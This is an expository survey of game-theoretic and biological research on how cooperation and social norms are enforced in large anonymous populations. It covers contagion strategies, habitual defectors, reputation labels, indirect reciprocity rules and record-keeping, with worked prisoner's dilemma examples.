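Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. In each period, every buyer meets a random seller, and neither knows who the other is. The seller decides whether to put effort into the product. The buyer, who cannot see the seller's decision, chooses between an expensive version and a cheap one. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

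| | Buyer buys expensive | Buyer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller takes trouble** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Seller takes no trouble** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always earns 1 more by taking no trouble. If a share p of sellers take trouble, the expensive version is worth 3p − 1 to the buyer on average and the cheap one is worth p, so she should buy the expensive version when more than half of sellers take trouble. In a single meeting, the only Nash equilibrium is for the seller to take no trouble and the buyer to choose the cheap version, which gives both of them 0.

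Suppose a market with 100 sellers relies on plain contagion, so that anyone who meets a departure from honest trade switches to the 0, 0 outcome for good. One seller cheats a buyer in period 1. The buyer must treat this as an isolated deviation, so she believes the other 99 sellers are still honest. In period 2 the expensive version is worth 1.97 to her on average and the cheap one 0.99. Buying the cheap version would also make an honest seller careless, and she might meet that seller again. Punishing therefore lowers her payoff both now and later, so she keeps buying the expensive version and the cheating seller goes unpunished.

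Deb and González-Díaz prove that with more than two sellers this strategy is not a sequential equilibrium at any δ. Ellison's amnesties and interleaved games would not make it one, because they reduce only the future losses from punishing, and this buyer loses nearly 1 immediately.

### Punishment that waits

The solution that Deb and González-Díaz found is to make victims wait until so many others have also been cheated that punishing is worthwhile. Play goes through three phases:

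- **Phase I.** Sellers take trouble and buyers buy expensive. A buyer who receives a bad product does nothing about it until the phase ends, and from then on buys only cheap. A seller who meets an unexpected purchase ignores it.
- **Phase II.** Sellers take no trouble, but buyers still buy expensive, so sellers earn 3 and buyers lose 1 in each period.
- **Phase III.** Honest trade resumes and lasts for ever. In Phases II and III, anyone who meets a departure from the plan switches permanently to careless selling or cheap buying.

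If a seller cheats in period 1, his customer will start punishing at the beginning of Phase II, and by Phase III both buyers and sellers will be spreading the breakdown. The seller will lose his later income whatever he does, so he may as well cheat for the rest of Phase I. If Phase I lasts 1,000 periods and there are 100 buyers, the chance that he meets every buyer is above 99.5%.

A buyer who receives a bad product in Phase I can work this out too. Sequential equilibrium requires her to treat slips as independent but doesn't determine when they happened, so Deb and González-Díaz let her believe that the trouble began with one seller in period 1. She then expects that nearly every other buyer has also been cheated and will start punishing when she does. Her own purchases will hardly affect the spread, and sellers make no effort in Phase II anyway, so her best choice is to buy the cheaper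 product.

Phase II is there to handle a very unlikely case. A buyer who received a bad product in all 1,000 periods of Phase I would realise that she had met the same seller every time and that nobody else had been cheated. But the seller doesn't know that he kept meeting her, and he will go on cheating in Phase III. Cooperation will break down whatever she does, so if Phase II is long enough she prefers to save 1 per period by buying cheap during it. Phase II must still be short compared with Phase I, or a seller who had cheated once might stop cheating to protect his large earnings in Phase II.

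The inference is harder for a player who first meets a departure in Phase III, because a long run of honest trades suggests that the breakdown has not spread far. Deb and González-Díaz show that this player still believes most others have switched if Phase I is long enough, both in absolute terms and relative to Phase II.

Patient players lose little in Phase II. If it lasted 50 periods, each buyer would give up at most 150 out of a total payoff of 20,000 at δ = 0.9999. The method works for a large class of games, provided the single meeting has an equilibrium in which each side would strictly lose by switching. Its incentives are strict, and the strategies need no adjustment when δ changes a little.

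The belief about period 1 is harder to accept. A buyer who is cheated for the first time in period 50,000 has to conclude that a seller started cheating in period 1. Most people would suspect that the cheating started recently, and a buyer who thought so would expect most sellers to be honest and would have no reason to punish.

### Counting the defectors

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) reach a much more general result without relying on contagion. Wolitzky illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has permission to defect.

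Suppose 20 people agree that Ann will defect in each of the next 1,000 periods while the other 19 cooperate. Nobody can recognise Ann, but each of the others should meet her in about one period out of 19, or about 53 times. If Bob secretly defects as well, the others will meet a defector about 105 times. Chance typically shifts these totals by only 7 to 10, so a player who counts more than 75 defections can be almost certain that somebody is cheating. A player cannot infer cheating from a single defection, because it might be Ann's, but over a long block an extra defector raises everyone else's count, and the group can respond.

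With g = ℓ = 1, Ann's permission lets her earn 2 per period, while each of the others averages about 0.89. The group can therefore favour one player even though nobody recognises her in a match. Contagion cannot do this because it eventually affects everybody alike.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky used this kind of play to prove a full folk theorem. Sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs that are possible under anonymity and that leave each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. The result holds without records, communication or a public random number, even if some pairs meet more often than others. The only condition on the game is that players' payoffs can vary independently, so that one player can be rewarded without rewarding everyone. Anonymity still rules out some arrangements. For example, nineteen people cannot cooperate with one another and defect only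 against Ann, because they cannot tell when they are facing her.

The strategies are complicated, and Wolitzky notes that they resemble equilibria for general games of private information more than they resemble contagion. Traders in a market seem unlikely to arrive at them by custom.

### Names and small gains

Two other general results change the assumptions to make the players' task easier. In *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb 2008), members of two communities may send each other a name before each game. Nobody can check the name, and a player may lie. Deb shows that patient players can still sustain all payoffs that are feasible and acceptable to everyone, in any game between the two communities.

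Deb, González Díaz and Renault (2013), in *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games*, allow no messages, but they require only that nobody can gain more than a very small amount by departing from the strategy. They measure payoffs as undiscounted long-run averages. They divide play into blocks, each longer than the one before. Anyone who meets a departure punishes until the end of the block, and then everyone starts afresh. A player can profit by cheating near the end of a block, when little time is left for punishment, but one period's profit is negligible in a long average.

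They defend this looser standard because people don't usually break a social norm for a tiny gain. This standard allows strategies that are simple to follow, work for any game and any number of communities, and recover from mistakes when a new block begins. They also find that a community can tolerate a limited number of free riders, who defect while the rest cooperate.

### When some people defect whatever happens

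These results assume that every player will follow the strategy if it is in their interest. A single seller who never makes an effort, whatever the consequences, would destroy cooperation in the market that Deb and González-Díaz describe. He would cheat almost every buyer during Phase I, and all of those buyers would start punishing in Phase II. If 1% of sellers were like this, a market of 100 randomly chosen sellers would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

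Habitual defectors also undermine counting. The 20 players can detect Bob only because they know that exactly one person should be defecting. If some of them may be habitual defectors, a count of 105 could mean either that Bob is cheating or that he is a habitual defector.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that habitual defectors rule out cooperation in large anonymous populations. Suppose each player is a habitual defector with some fixed probability z > 0, independently of the others. However small z is, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fall to the level of mutual defection as N grows, in every Nash equilibrium and at every δ. This holds even for the elaborate strategies in the anonymous folk theorem.

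### Why one more defector goes unnoticed

To prove this, suppose Ann is an ordinary player, meaning someone who defects only when it pays, and that 10 of the others are habitual defectors. If she defects in every period from the start, the population behaves exactly as it would if there were 11 habitual defectors and she were one of them. Even someone who observed every move could not tell the two cases apart.

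The other players can therefore deter Ann only by cooperating less when there are 11 permanent defectors than when there are 10. But in a town of 1,000 where 1% of people are habitual defectors, there will often be 11 even if Ann cooperates. The probability of exactly 10 among the other 999 people is 12.6%, and the probability of exactly 11 is 11.4%. The players would have to punish one another in the second case almost as often as they cooperated in the first.

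Let qₙ be the probability that n of the other players are habitual defectors. If Ann follows the equilibrium, the population contains n permanent defectors with probability qₙ. If she always defects, it contains n+1 with that probability. Let Δ be the largest change this shift makes to the probability of any event about the number of permanent defectors, such as there being at least 11.

If the distribution of the number of habitual defectors has a single peak, Δ is the probability of the most likely number. Adding one defector raises the probability of the event "the number is above the peak" more than that of any other event, and the increase is exactly the probability of the peak. For independent types, Δ is about 1/√(2πNz(1−z)). With z at 1%, this is 0.13 for 1,000 players and 0.013 for 100,000.

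Suppose g = ℓ = 1, and fix the number of habitual defectors. If ordinary players cooperate a share α of the time, they earn on average at most α from one another and at most zero from habitual defectors. A habitual defector earns 2α on average from ordinary players, and meets them slightly more often than they meet one another. So habitual defectors earn at least twice as much as ordinary players, in every period and for every n.

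Let U be the average payoff of an ordinary player. If Ann always defects, she receives what a habitual defector receives when there is one more of them, which is at least twice an ordinary player's payoff in that population. Moving the distribution by one step can reduce the expected value of a payoff between 0 and 1 by at most Δ. So Ann can secure at least 2(U − Δ). In equilibrium she must not prefer this, which means

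U ≥ 2(U − Δ), and therefore U ≤ 2Δ.

For other payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky give the bound as U ≤ Δ(1+g)/min(g, ℓ), where min(g, ℓ) is the smaller of the two. The discount factor appears nowhere, because the argument compares two lifetimes and never asks when the payoffs arrive. With 1% of players habitual defectors and g = ℓ = 1, the limits are:

| Players | Expected habitual defectors | Shift Δ | Highest average payoff |
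|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

Full cooperation would give a payoff of 1. In the town of 1,000, 99% of people are willing to cooperate with one another, but they can achieve at most a quarter of that payoff.

The bound weakens when cheating is only slightly tempting. With g = ℓ = 0.1, Δ is multiplied by 11 instead of 2, so the limit for the town is above 1 and rules nothing out. At 100,000 players, the limit is 0.14. It halves each time the population quadruples, because Δ shrinks with the square root of N. The theorem guarantees that cooperation disappears as the population grows, but when the temptation is weak, that can take a population the size of a large city. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether any equilibrium reaches this upper bound.

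### Uncertainty about the number

The result depends on players not knowing how many habitual defectors there are. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of this number smooth if Δ tends to 0 as N grows. For the usual single-peaked distributions, this means that the probability of any exact number must tend to 0. The condition holds if each player is independently a habitual defector with any fixed probability z between 0 and 1.

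The condition fails when the expected number of habitual defectors stays constant as the population grows. With an average of one defector, Δ settles at about 0.37, and with ten it stays close to 0.13, whether the population is a thousand or a million. The bound still applies and can still be severe, but it no longer falls to zero.

It also fails if players know the exact number of habitual defectors. Suppose everyone knows that the town has ten, but not who they are. An ordinary player who always defected would make eleven, and over a long enough block the others could detect this, just as the 20 players could detect Bob. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient players could cooperate in this case, but have not proved it. With ℓ = 1, ordinary players would then earn about 0.98 each. The bound also has no force if the number is certain to be even, because one pretender makes it odd and Δ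 is then 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider this case rather artificial.

A thousand habitual defectors do less damage to cooperation when everyone knows their exact number than ten do when there might as easily be nine or eleven. In practice nobody knows the exact number, and it varies enough to hide one player who pretends to be a habitual defector.

The conclusion still holds if some players always cooperate or follow some other fixed rule, as long as each player has a fixed chance of being a habitual defector. The theorem also allows some pairs to meet more often than others, but with g = ℓ = 1, the most frequent pair may meet at most about 1.4 times as often as the least frequent. This excludes most real towns, where people meet their neighbours far more often than they meet strangers.

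### Smaller groups

An anonymous community could respond by splitting up, since a small group may contain no habitual defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky work out the best group size under contagion strategies when players are very patient and opportunities to trade grow in proportion to the group. A single habitual defector destroys all cooperation, so each additional member adds opportunities to trade but also raises the risk of collapse. The best size is about 1/z, where z is each person's chance of being a habitual defector, or 100 people when z is 1%. A group of that size has only a 37% chance of containing no habitual defectors.

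A more forgiving strategy can do better. With g = ℓ = 1, suppose ordinary players' payoffs halve with each additional habitual defector. Ann would then have no reason to pretend to be one, even if she learned how many there were. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that patient players can get close to this pattern. It would raise the best size to about 200, but in the town of 1,000 it would leave an average payoff below 0.01.

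In this account, circles of trust stay small however patient people are, and they grow only if habitual defectors become rarer. Economists often attribute small circles to impatience instead, saying that people cooperate only with those they will meet again soon.

### Partners who recognise each other

Anonymity is an extreme assumption, since most people can recognise someone who has cheated them. If players can recognise past cheaters, habitual defectors no longer rule out cooperation altogether. Each pair can base cooperation on its own past play, as in the hamlet of 20, provided (1−δ)N is small.

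Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation fails when people seldom meet the same partner twice, even though partners recognise each other. In the version Wolitzky reports, if each player is independently a habitual defector with a fixed probability, average payoffs approach those of mutual defection when (1−δ)N is large. An earlier version of the proof required (1−δ)√N to be large, which left open a wide range of populations where community enforcement might have helped.

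The reason is that players learn about one another too slowly. Collective punishment fails for the same reason as under anonymity, so the community has to identify defectors and punish them individually. Each match shows a player only whether one partner cooperated or defected, so learning something useful about each of 1,000 people takes on the order of 1,000 matches. In the town with δ = 0.99, a punishment that arrives after 1,000 periods has a weight of 0.00004, which is too small to deter anyone.

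In the city of a million with g = 1, contagion could deter cheating at a δ of about 0.965 if there were no habitual defectors. At that δ, (1−δ)N is 35,000, so the theorem suggests that there would be almost no cooperation with habitual defectors, though it gives no exact threshold. Without conversation, the community can therefore achieve little more than pairs could on their own.

The result still holds for a large enough population even if players see the latest moves of ten randomly chosen people each period, or ten measures of how much cooperation there is overall. The theorem does not cover information about a player's next partner, and knowing only that partner's last move can sometimes sustain cooperation in a population of any size.

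### Keeping defectors below the average

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, found that when everyone sees everything and can recognise everyone, whether cooperation survives depends on whether the community can hurt a defector more than it hurts itself. If a selfish action always leaves the person who takes it better off than the average member, and this advantage grows with the share of people acting otherwise, large populations with habitual defectors end up taking that action almost all the time.

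In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is an action of this kind only when players are anonymous. If partners recognise each other, the other players can cooperate among themselves and defect only against the cheat, whose payoff then falls well below the average.

Their example of a public project is less obvious. Each period, everyone decides whether to work for the common good and may also send money to anyone else, with one cent of every dollar lost on the way. Rewarding those who work fails because somebody has to pay the rewards, and a person who neither works nor pays still benefits from the project. Such people always end up better off than average, so in a large population almost nobody works. Compulsory fines on shirkers would solve the problem, because a fine can leave a shirker worse off than average. A few rich employers whom everybody knows to pay reliably could also solve it,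 but workers paying one another could not.

Spillovers produce the same difficulty. Suppose helping someone costs the helper 1, gives the recipient 3 and also gives every other member of the community a benefit X. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition, the threshold for X is half the difference between the recipient's gain and the helper's cost, which here is 1. Patient ordinary players can sustain help if X is below 1, but almost nobody in a large population helps if X is above 1. Help that does more good to bystanders is harder to enforce, because a shunned free rider still benefits when the others help one another.

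When the selfish action lacks this advantage and everyone sees every move, sufficiently patient ordinary players can generally cooperate, so the dividing line between the two cases is fairly sharp.

### Refusals that fade away

Dilmé's *Helping Behavior in Large Societies* (2016) appears at first to contradict these results. It finds equilibria in which help continues even though players are anonymous, see only their own matches, and some never help.

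In each match, one player may be able to give the other help that costs the giver less than it is worth to the recipient. In the equilibria Dilmé constructs, players in a large society behave almost as in tit-for-tat: a player usually repeats whatever he did, or received, in the previous period. Someone who refuses help therefore starts a refusal that passes from person to person, but on average its effect slowly dies away instead of multiplying as defections do under contagion. The refuser saves the cost of helping, but for a long time afterwards others are slightly less likely to help him. These two effects balance exactly, which is possible because the cost of helping does not depend on what anyone else does or, in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, because g equals ℓ.

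Dilmé finds that such equilibria generally survive people who never help, people who arrive and leave, and mistakes. The amount of help in the society changes smoothly over time, whereas contagion with amnesties swings between full cooperation and none. But total disruption must not be too large, because every disruption erases some of the information in refusals. If some people never help, the society also cannot reach full help in the long run.

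A rough calculation shows how this fits with Sugaya and Wolitzky. In a society of N people, a refusal comes back to the person who started it with a probability of about 1/N per period, until it reaches someone who never helps anyway and stops circulating. If such people make up a share z of the population, this takes about 1/z periods. The refuser therefore expects to lose about 1/(zN) of the value of being helped, even if he is very patient. Helping is worthwhile only if being helped is worth at least about zN times what the helper gives up, where zN is the number of people who never help.

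With one such person in the town, this is a mild requirement. With ten, help must be worth about ten times its cost. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit for those payoffs is ten times 0.13, which is above 1, so the two results agree. In a city of 100,000 where 1% of people never help, help must be worth about 1,000 times its cost. Dilmé's equilibria require total disruption to stay bounded as the society grows, while Sugaya and Wolitzky hold the share of habitual defectors constant, so their number grows without bound.

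Dilmé's mechanism is also delicate because gains and losses balance exactly, leaving players always indifferent between helping and refusing. A player slightly less patient than the rest would strictly prefer to refuse.

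## Labels and social standing

Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, quotes a surfing magazine's account of summer camps where anyone who cuts in on too many waves has to wear a bright pink jersey the next day. Other surfers may then freely cut in on the wearer. The jersey shows strangers whom to punish, limits the punishment to one day, and excuses those who carry it out.

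In the second theorem of *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori proved that patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each carries a label that a partner sees before acting. After every match, a fixed rule updates both labels using only the two old labels and the two actions. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, describes the label in Kandori's equilibrium as the number of periods for which others should still punish the player. A player who fails to punish a partner labeled for punishment is then labeled for punishment too.

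### A rule with two labels

The smallest version has two labels, good and bad, and a bad label lasts one period if its holder accepts the punishment.

| Your label | Partner's label | What you should do | Next label if you do it | Next label if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Cooperate | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Defect | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Cooperate | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Defect | Good | Bad |

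Take g = ℓ = 1, as in the parcel swap, and suppose Ann cheats Bob when both have good labels. She earns 2 instead of 1, and her label turns bad. In the next period she meets Cat, whose label is good. Cat defects and earns 2, while Ann cooperates and earns −1, which makes her label good again. Ann gained 1 by cheating and lost 2 a period later, so she has no incentive to cheat if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.5. The threshold is the same for a fixed pair, a town of 1,000 and a city of a million. Contagion requires a δ of at least 0.93 in the town and 0.965 in the city.

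If Ann refused to cooperate with Cat, she would save 1 today, but her label would stay bad and she would earn −1 instead of 1 in the next period. She therefore accepts the punishment at the same threshold, δ ≥ 0.5. The rule also gives Cat a reason to punish Ann, because defecting while Ann cooperates earns Cat 2 instead of 1 and keeps Cat's label good.

With labels, players do not have to guess how far defection has spread. A player with a good label earns 1 against a good partner and 2 against a bad one, while a player with a bad label earns −1 against a good partner and 0 against a bad one. A good label therefore raises the next period's payoff by 2 whoever the partner is. For other payoffs, the gain is 1+ℓ against a good partner and 1+g against a bad one. The rule works under any belief about the spread of defection if δ times the smaller gain is at least the larger of g and ℓ.

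Kandori's marks can last longer. Hasker (2007), in *Social norms and choice*, works out Kandori's strategy for the prisoner's dilemma with a two-period mark and finds that it requires a δ of at least 0.71 when payoffs are equivalent to g = ℓ = 1. Refusing the punishment restarts the mark, so a player who accepts it benefits only two periods later, and the condition becomes 2δ² ≥ 1. For a ten-period mark the threshold is 0.93. Longer marks deter larger temptations, but they also make offenders less willing to accept punishment and require more labels, one for each remaining period. Dal Bó points out that two labels are enough if offenders who have accepted punishment are forgiven with some probability in each period.

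Labels also limit the damage from mistakes. In the city of a million, 100 mistaken defections per period made contagion fail. Under the two-label rule, the same mistakes leave only about 100 people with bad labels at any time, and average payoffs are about 0.9998. If 1% of people are habitual defectors, they nearly always have bad labels. Others can defect against them without losing a good label, so ordinary players still average about 0.99 in a population of any size. Sugaya and Wolitzky's impossibility result does not apply, because labels give players information about their next partners.

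### Why the rule must excuse punishment

Suppose the label recorded only a player's last action, so that cooperating made it good and defecting made it bad. Cat is supposed to defect against a partner with a bad label, but this would turn her own label bad. With g = ℓ = 1, defecting gains her 1 whatever her partner does, and it always leaves her with a bad label. So if she would cooperate with a partner whose label is good in order to protect her own, she would also cooperate with one whose label is bad. Nobody punishes, so players have no reason to avoid a bad label, and everyone defects. Records of past actions can support some cooperation when g and ℓ differ.

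The rule therefore has to distinguish cheating from punishment, which takes far more information than one past move. To judge whether Cat was right to defect against Ann, a new partner must know Ann's label at the time. Ann's label depends on whether she had treated Bob properly, which depends on Bob's label, and so on back to the first period. Jindani notes that the information needed grows without limit as the game goes on, whereas a label summarizes the whole chain in one word.

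However, someone has to keep track of the labels. Jindani describes Kandori's model as relying on an outside clearinghouse that recognises every deviation, and quotes Kandori's conclusion that how this information travels is perhaps the most important question he left open.

Jindani addresses this by letting players meet at least three partners in each period. They see what a partner did recently and what most people did in the same situation. A trader who cheated someone most others dealt with honestly was not punishing them, and one who dealt honestly with someone most others punished was failing to punish. Both can expect punishment. In his prisoner's dilemma example, players need to look back only one period. The equilibrium survives occasional mistakes and a few people who act at random. It fails if the only errors are in what people observe, because everyone then assumes they misperceived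 an odd action and nobody punishes it.

### Other games and chosen partners

Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995), in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games*, developed a similar model in which each player has a social status. Updating is what they called local, meaning that a player's new status depends only on what happened in that player's own match. Hasker notes that they assumed infinitely many players. One person's cheating then cannot change the share of players with a bad status, so they could set aside the question of what to do when many players have a bad status. Dal Bó observes that their equilibrium also does not require players to want to punish after an unexpected deviation.

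Kandori's theorem covers finite populations, but it applies only to games in which a marked player has some action that makes punishing them worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the marked player cooperates while the punisher defects. In a game without such an action, the punisher might prefer to acquire a mark rather than punish.

The reward for punishing causes trouble when people choose their partners, because a marked player is then the most profitable person to meet. In Hasker's example, three of four people have just broken the rule, and the one with a clean label chooses a partner first, avoiding repeat offenders. The woman he chooses is supposed to accept her punishment by cooperating, which earns her −1. If she refuses, he will choose someone else next time, and she will meet another marked player and earn 0 instead of −1. Accepting the punishment lowers her payoff by 1 now and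 raises her later payoff by only δ(2δ − 1), which is less than 1 for any δ. Hasker fixes this by punishing only the most recent offender in any meeting and forgiving the other.

### Kings, serfs and castes

Kandori, and Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, studied two groups whose members all earn the same. Dal Bó dropped this restriction and found that the same mechanism can support extreme inequality.

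In his first example, four people meet at random, with g = 1 and ℓ = 1.5 once his payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation pays 1. One of them, the king, always defects, and the other three, the serfs, cooperate with everyone, including him. The king earns 2 per period and each serf averages one sixth. If anyone deviates, everyone defects from then on. A serf loses 1.5 by cooperating with the king, but refusing would also end cooperation with the other serfs, so serfs obey if δ is at least 0.9. With a single serf, the king could average at most 1.4, because the serf would have no other relationships to protect.

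This norm punishes everybody for one person's disobedience. Dal Bó also considers personal punishment, under which two people who have never deviated treat each other as usual, whatever others have done. If the king and the obedient serfs defect against a rebel, each obedient serf earns 0 from the rebel, 1 from the other serf and −1.5 from the king, for an average of −1/6. A serf is therefore tempted to join the rebel and earn 0. But if the rebel has to cooperate while others defect, an obedient serf averages 0.5, three times the usual amount, so patient serfs will enforce the norm even though it exploits them.

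Dal Bó compares this with Akerlof's description of marriage rules in India, where people who broke caste rules became outcastes, as did anyone who failed to treat an outcaste as the rules required.

His second example has ten identical people in three castes, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The one high-caste person always defects. The three middle-caste people cooperate with each other and with the high-caste person, but defect against the low caste. The six low-caste people cooperate with everyone. In the rescaled payoffs, the high-caste person earns 2, each middle-caste person 1.5 and each low-caste person 1/3. The total is 8.5 per period, compared with 10 if everyone cooperated. Labels can sustain either outcome if people are patient enough, so the theorem does not imply that full cooperation will arise.

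Castes in this model are arbitrary, but Dal Bó suggests that in reality they may follow race, religion or gender. Economists usually explain discrimination by differences in taste, skill or wealth. In his account, discrimination can persist without any such difference, because others would punish anyone who treated the low caste as equals.

### The same idea in evolutionary biology

Biologists call cooperation through reputation "indirect reciprocity." In their usual model, a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c to the donor. If two people each act as donor to the other once, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = c/(b−c). The parcel swap is the case b = 2, c = 1.

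In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which helping raises a donor's score, refusing lowers it, and donors help those with high scores. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2001 that donors have no reason to look at a recipient's score, since refusing a bad recipient lowers the donor's own score. Cat faced the same problem when her label recorded only her last action. Leimar and Hammerstein favoured standing, under which refusing someone in bad standing does not harm the donor's own. Jindani notes that the economist Robert Sugden had already given a simpler version of Kandori's label result in 1986.

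Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched every rule of this type with two labels. A rule must judge eight cases, one for each combination of donor's label, recipient's label and action, which gives 256 ways of judging. There are 16 ways of acting on two labels, so there are 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, produce nearly full cooperation when errors are rare, and resist any rare alternative. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list them, and they share this pattern:

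| Donor | Recipient | Donor should | Label after helping | Label after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Either | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the labels | Either | Either |

The three open entries can be filled in eight ways. Two bad players should help each other only if helping earns a good label and refusing earns a bad one. Stern judging, the two-label rule that Ann and Cat followed, is one of the eight. Simple standing differs from it only in that helping a bad person also earns the donor a good label.

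Glynatsi and colleagues derive an exact test of whether a rule is stable. For each pair of labels, take the probability that helping earns a good label, subtract the probability that refusing does, and multiply by the long-run value of a good label. The result must exceed c where the rule calls for help and be less than c where it calls for refusal. Under stern judging and simple standing, a good label is worth exactly b, so without errors both rules are stable whenever b > c. If players discount the future, the condition is δb ≥ c, which for the parcel swap is again δ ≥ 0.5. Errors increase the benefit required. If 10% of labels are wrong, 10% of intended help fails, and 10% of refusals look like help, b must be at least 1.54 times c.

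Sixteen other rules also support full cooperation, but only if b > 2c. Under these rules, a donor with a bad label regains a good one by refusing to help instead of by helping. The donor therefore saves c, which makes the bad label less of a punishment.

Economists and biologists both concluded that a label must not count justified punishment as an offence, but they test rules differently. Economists use sequential equilibrium, which covers every possible history, whereas biologists use evolutionary stability, which requires only that a few people following another rule earn less than the rest once the proportions of good and bad labels have settled. Glynatsi and colleagues compare each rule with the 15 other ways of acting on two labels. The difference between the tests hardly matters for stern judging and simple standing, because a good label is worth b however many people have bad ones.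 For the other six rules, the value of a good label depends on the share of people who have one.

### When people disagree about a label

These results assume that everyone agrees on everyone's label. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority assign each label and the whole population adopt it. Without one, people form their own opinions from what they happen to see.

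Suppose Eve misreads one of Bob's actions and thinks he is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. When Ann helps Bob, the others approve. Under stern judging, Eve decides that Ann is bad too, because she helped a bad person. A disagreement about the recipient always becomes a disagreement about the donor, and new misreadings add to it. If two observers each misread 5% of actions, the chance that they disagree about someone is about 9.5% after they have judged everybody once, 33% after five rounds and 44% after ten. It approaches 50%, as if they had judged people by tossing coins.

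Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated this for all eight rules in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. Each observer saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. Under stern judging, opinions became random. Under the rule called judging, which also condemns helping a bad person but never lets a bad person regain good standing by interacting with another bad person, everyone ended up thinking everyone else was bad.

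They then let 50 players imitate the more successful among them, choosing between always helping, always refusing and one of the eight rules, with b five times c. Populations used four of the rules, including stern judging and simple standing, less than 1% of the time. All four give a good label to a bad person who refuses another bad person, so habitual defectors regain good labels by refusing one another. This does little harm when defectors are 1% of the population, but much more when they are common. Only consistent standing prevailed, and populations used it 89% of the time. It condemns a good person who helps a bad one, but requires two bad people to help each other. Even under this rule, cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when the researchers varied the benefits and the error rates.

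Leniency can slow the spread of disagreement. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the eight rules recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, depending mainly on how they judge a good person who helps a bad one. Under simple standing, Eve still thinks well of Ann, so Eve's mistake about Bob doesn't spread. But simple standing fails because it also lets habitual defectors clear their names.

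Another remedy is to replace the two labels with a graded score, so that one misread action lowers Bob's score slightly instead of turning him from good to bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that graded scores can protect cooperation when people judge privately and make errors.

Generous scoring, a rule that Glynatsi and colleagues analyse, ignores the recipient's label, so Eve's opinion of Bob does not affect her opinion of Ann. Helping always earns a good label, and refusing earns one with probability 1 − c/b, or one half in the parcel swap. A donor is no worse off for refusing a bad recipient, because the expected loss from the worse label equals the cost saved. But this makes every way of behaving equally profitable, as in Dilmé's model, so nothing stops people from drifting towards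 always helping, which would let defectors prosper.

Li and Lukyanov (2025) use an even simpler label, a stigma that a player receives only for defecting against someone who cooperated. Only the player's next partner sees it. If that partner defects and the stigmatised player does too, neither receives a new stigma, so the partner can punish without being stigmatised. The rule can be applied without knowing earlier labels, although someone still has to report truthfully what the two players did.

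## Records of past behaviour in very large populations

Under label rules, somebody must assign every label. Records of what a person has done, such as credit histories and seller ratings, are easier to obtain. Theorists have asked how little such a record can contain and still support cooperation, usually in a population so large that no single person affects the whole.

Suppose the population is infinite and players know only what happened in their own matches. Ann cheats Bob, and defection spreads from them. After ten periods it has reached about 1,000 people, but in an infinite population the chance that Ann ever meets one of them is zero, so her later partners treat her as if she had been honest. She is never punished for cheating, and since the same is true of everyone else, everyone defects.

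In a large city where people sometimes defect by mistake, one more defection changes almost nothing, so deterrence is about as weak as in an infinite population. Ann will behave honestly only if her next partner knows something about her past behaviour.

### What goes on the record

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky sort records by their contents. A first-order record lists only the holder's own actions. A second-order record also shows what each partner did to the holder. Higher-order records can also take account of the partners' own records at the time, as Kandori's labels do. Ratings on eBay are first-order, because raters don't know how their partner's earlier partners behaved. Airbnb users can also look up the feedback a partner left for others, which is second-order information.

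Second-order records can support almost full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if players expect to interact many times and recording errors are rare. Players begin in good standing and lose it by defecting against someone who cooperated. When Cat, in good standing, meets Ann, in bad standing, both defect, and mutual defection doesn't count against Cat. If Ann had been in good standing, she would have cooperated, and a defection by Cat would have been recorded as one against a cooperator. Later partners can therefore tell from Ann's recorded move whether Cat's defection was justified, without tracing a chain of labels back to the first period.

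First-order records lack this check, because a defection leaves the same mark on Cat's record whether she was cheating or punishing. Let R be the amount by which one mark lowers her later payoffs. Defecting against a partner who cooperates gains her g, so she cooperates with him only if R is at least g. Defecting against a partner who defects spares her a loss of ℓ, so she punishes him only if R is at most ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if g is no larger than ℓ.

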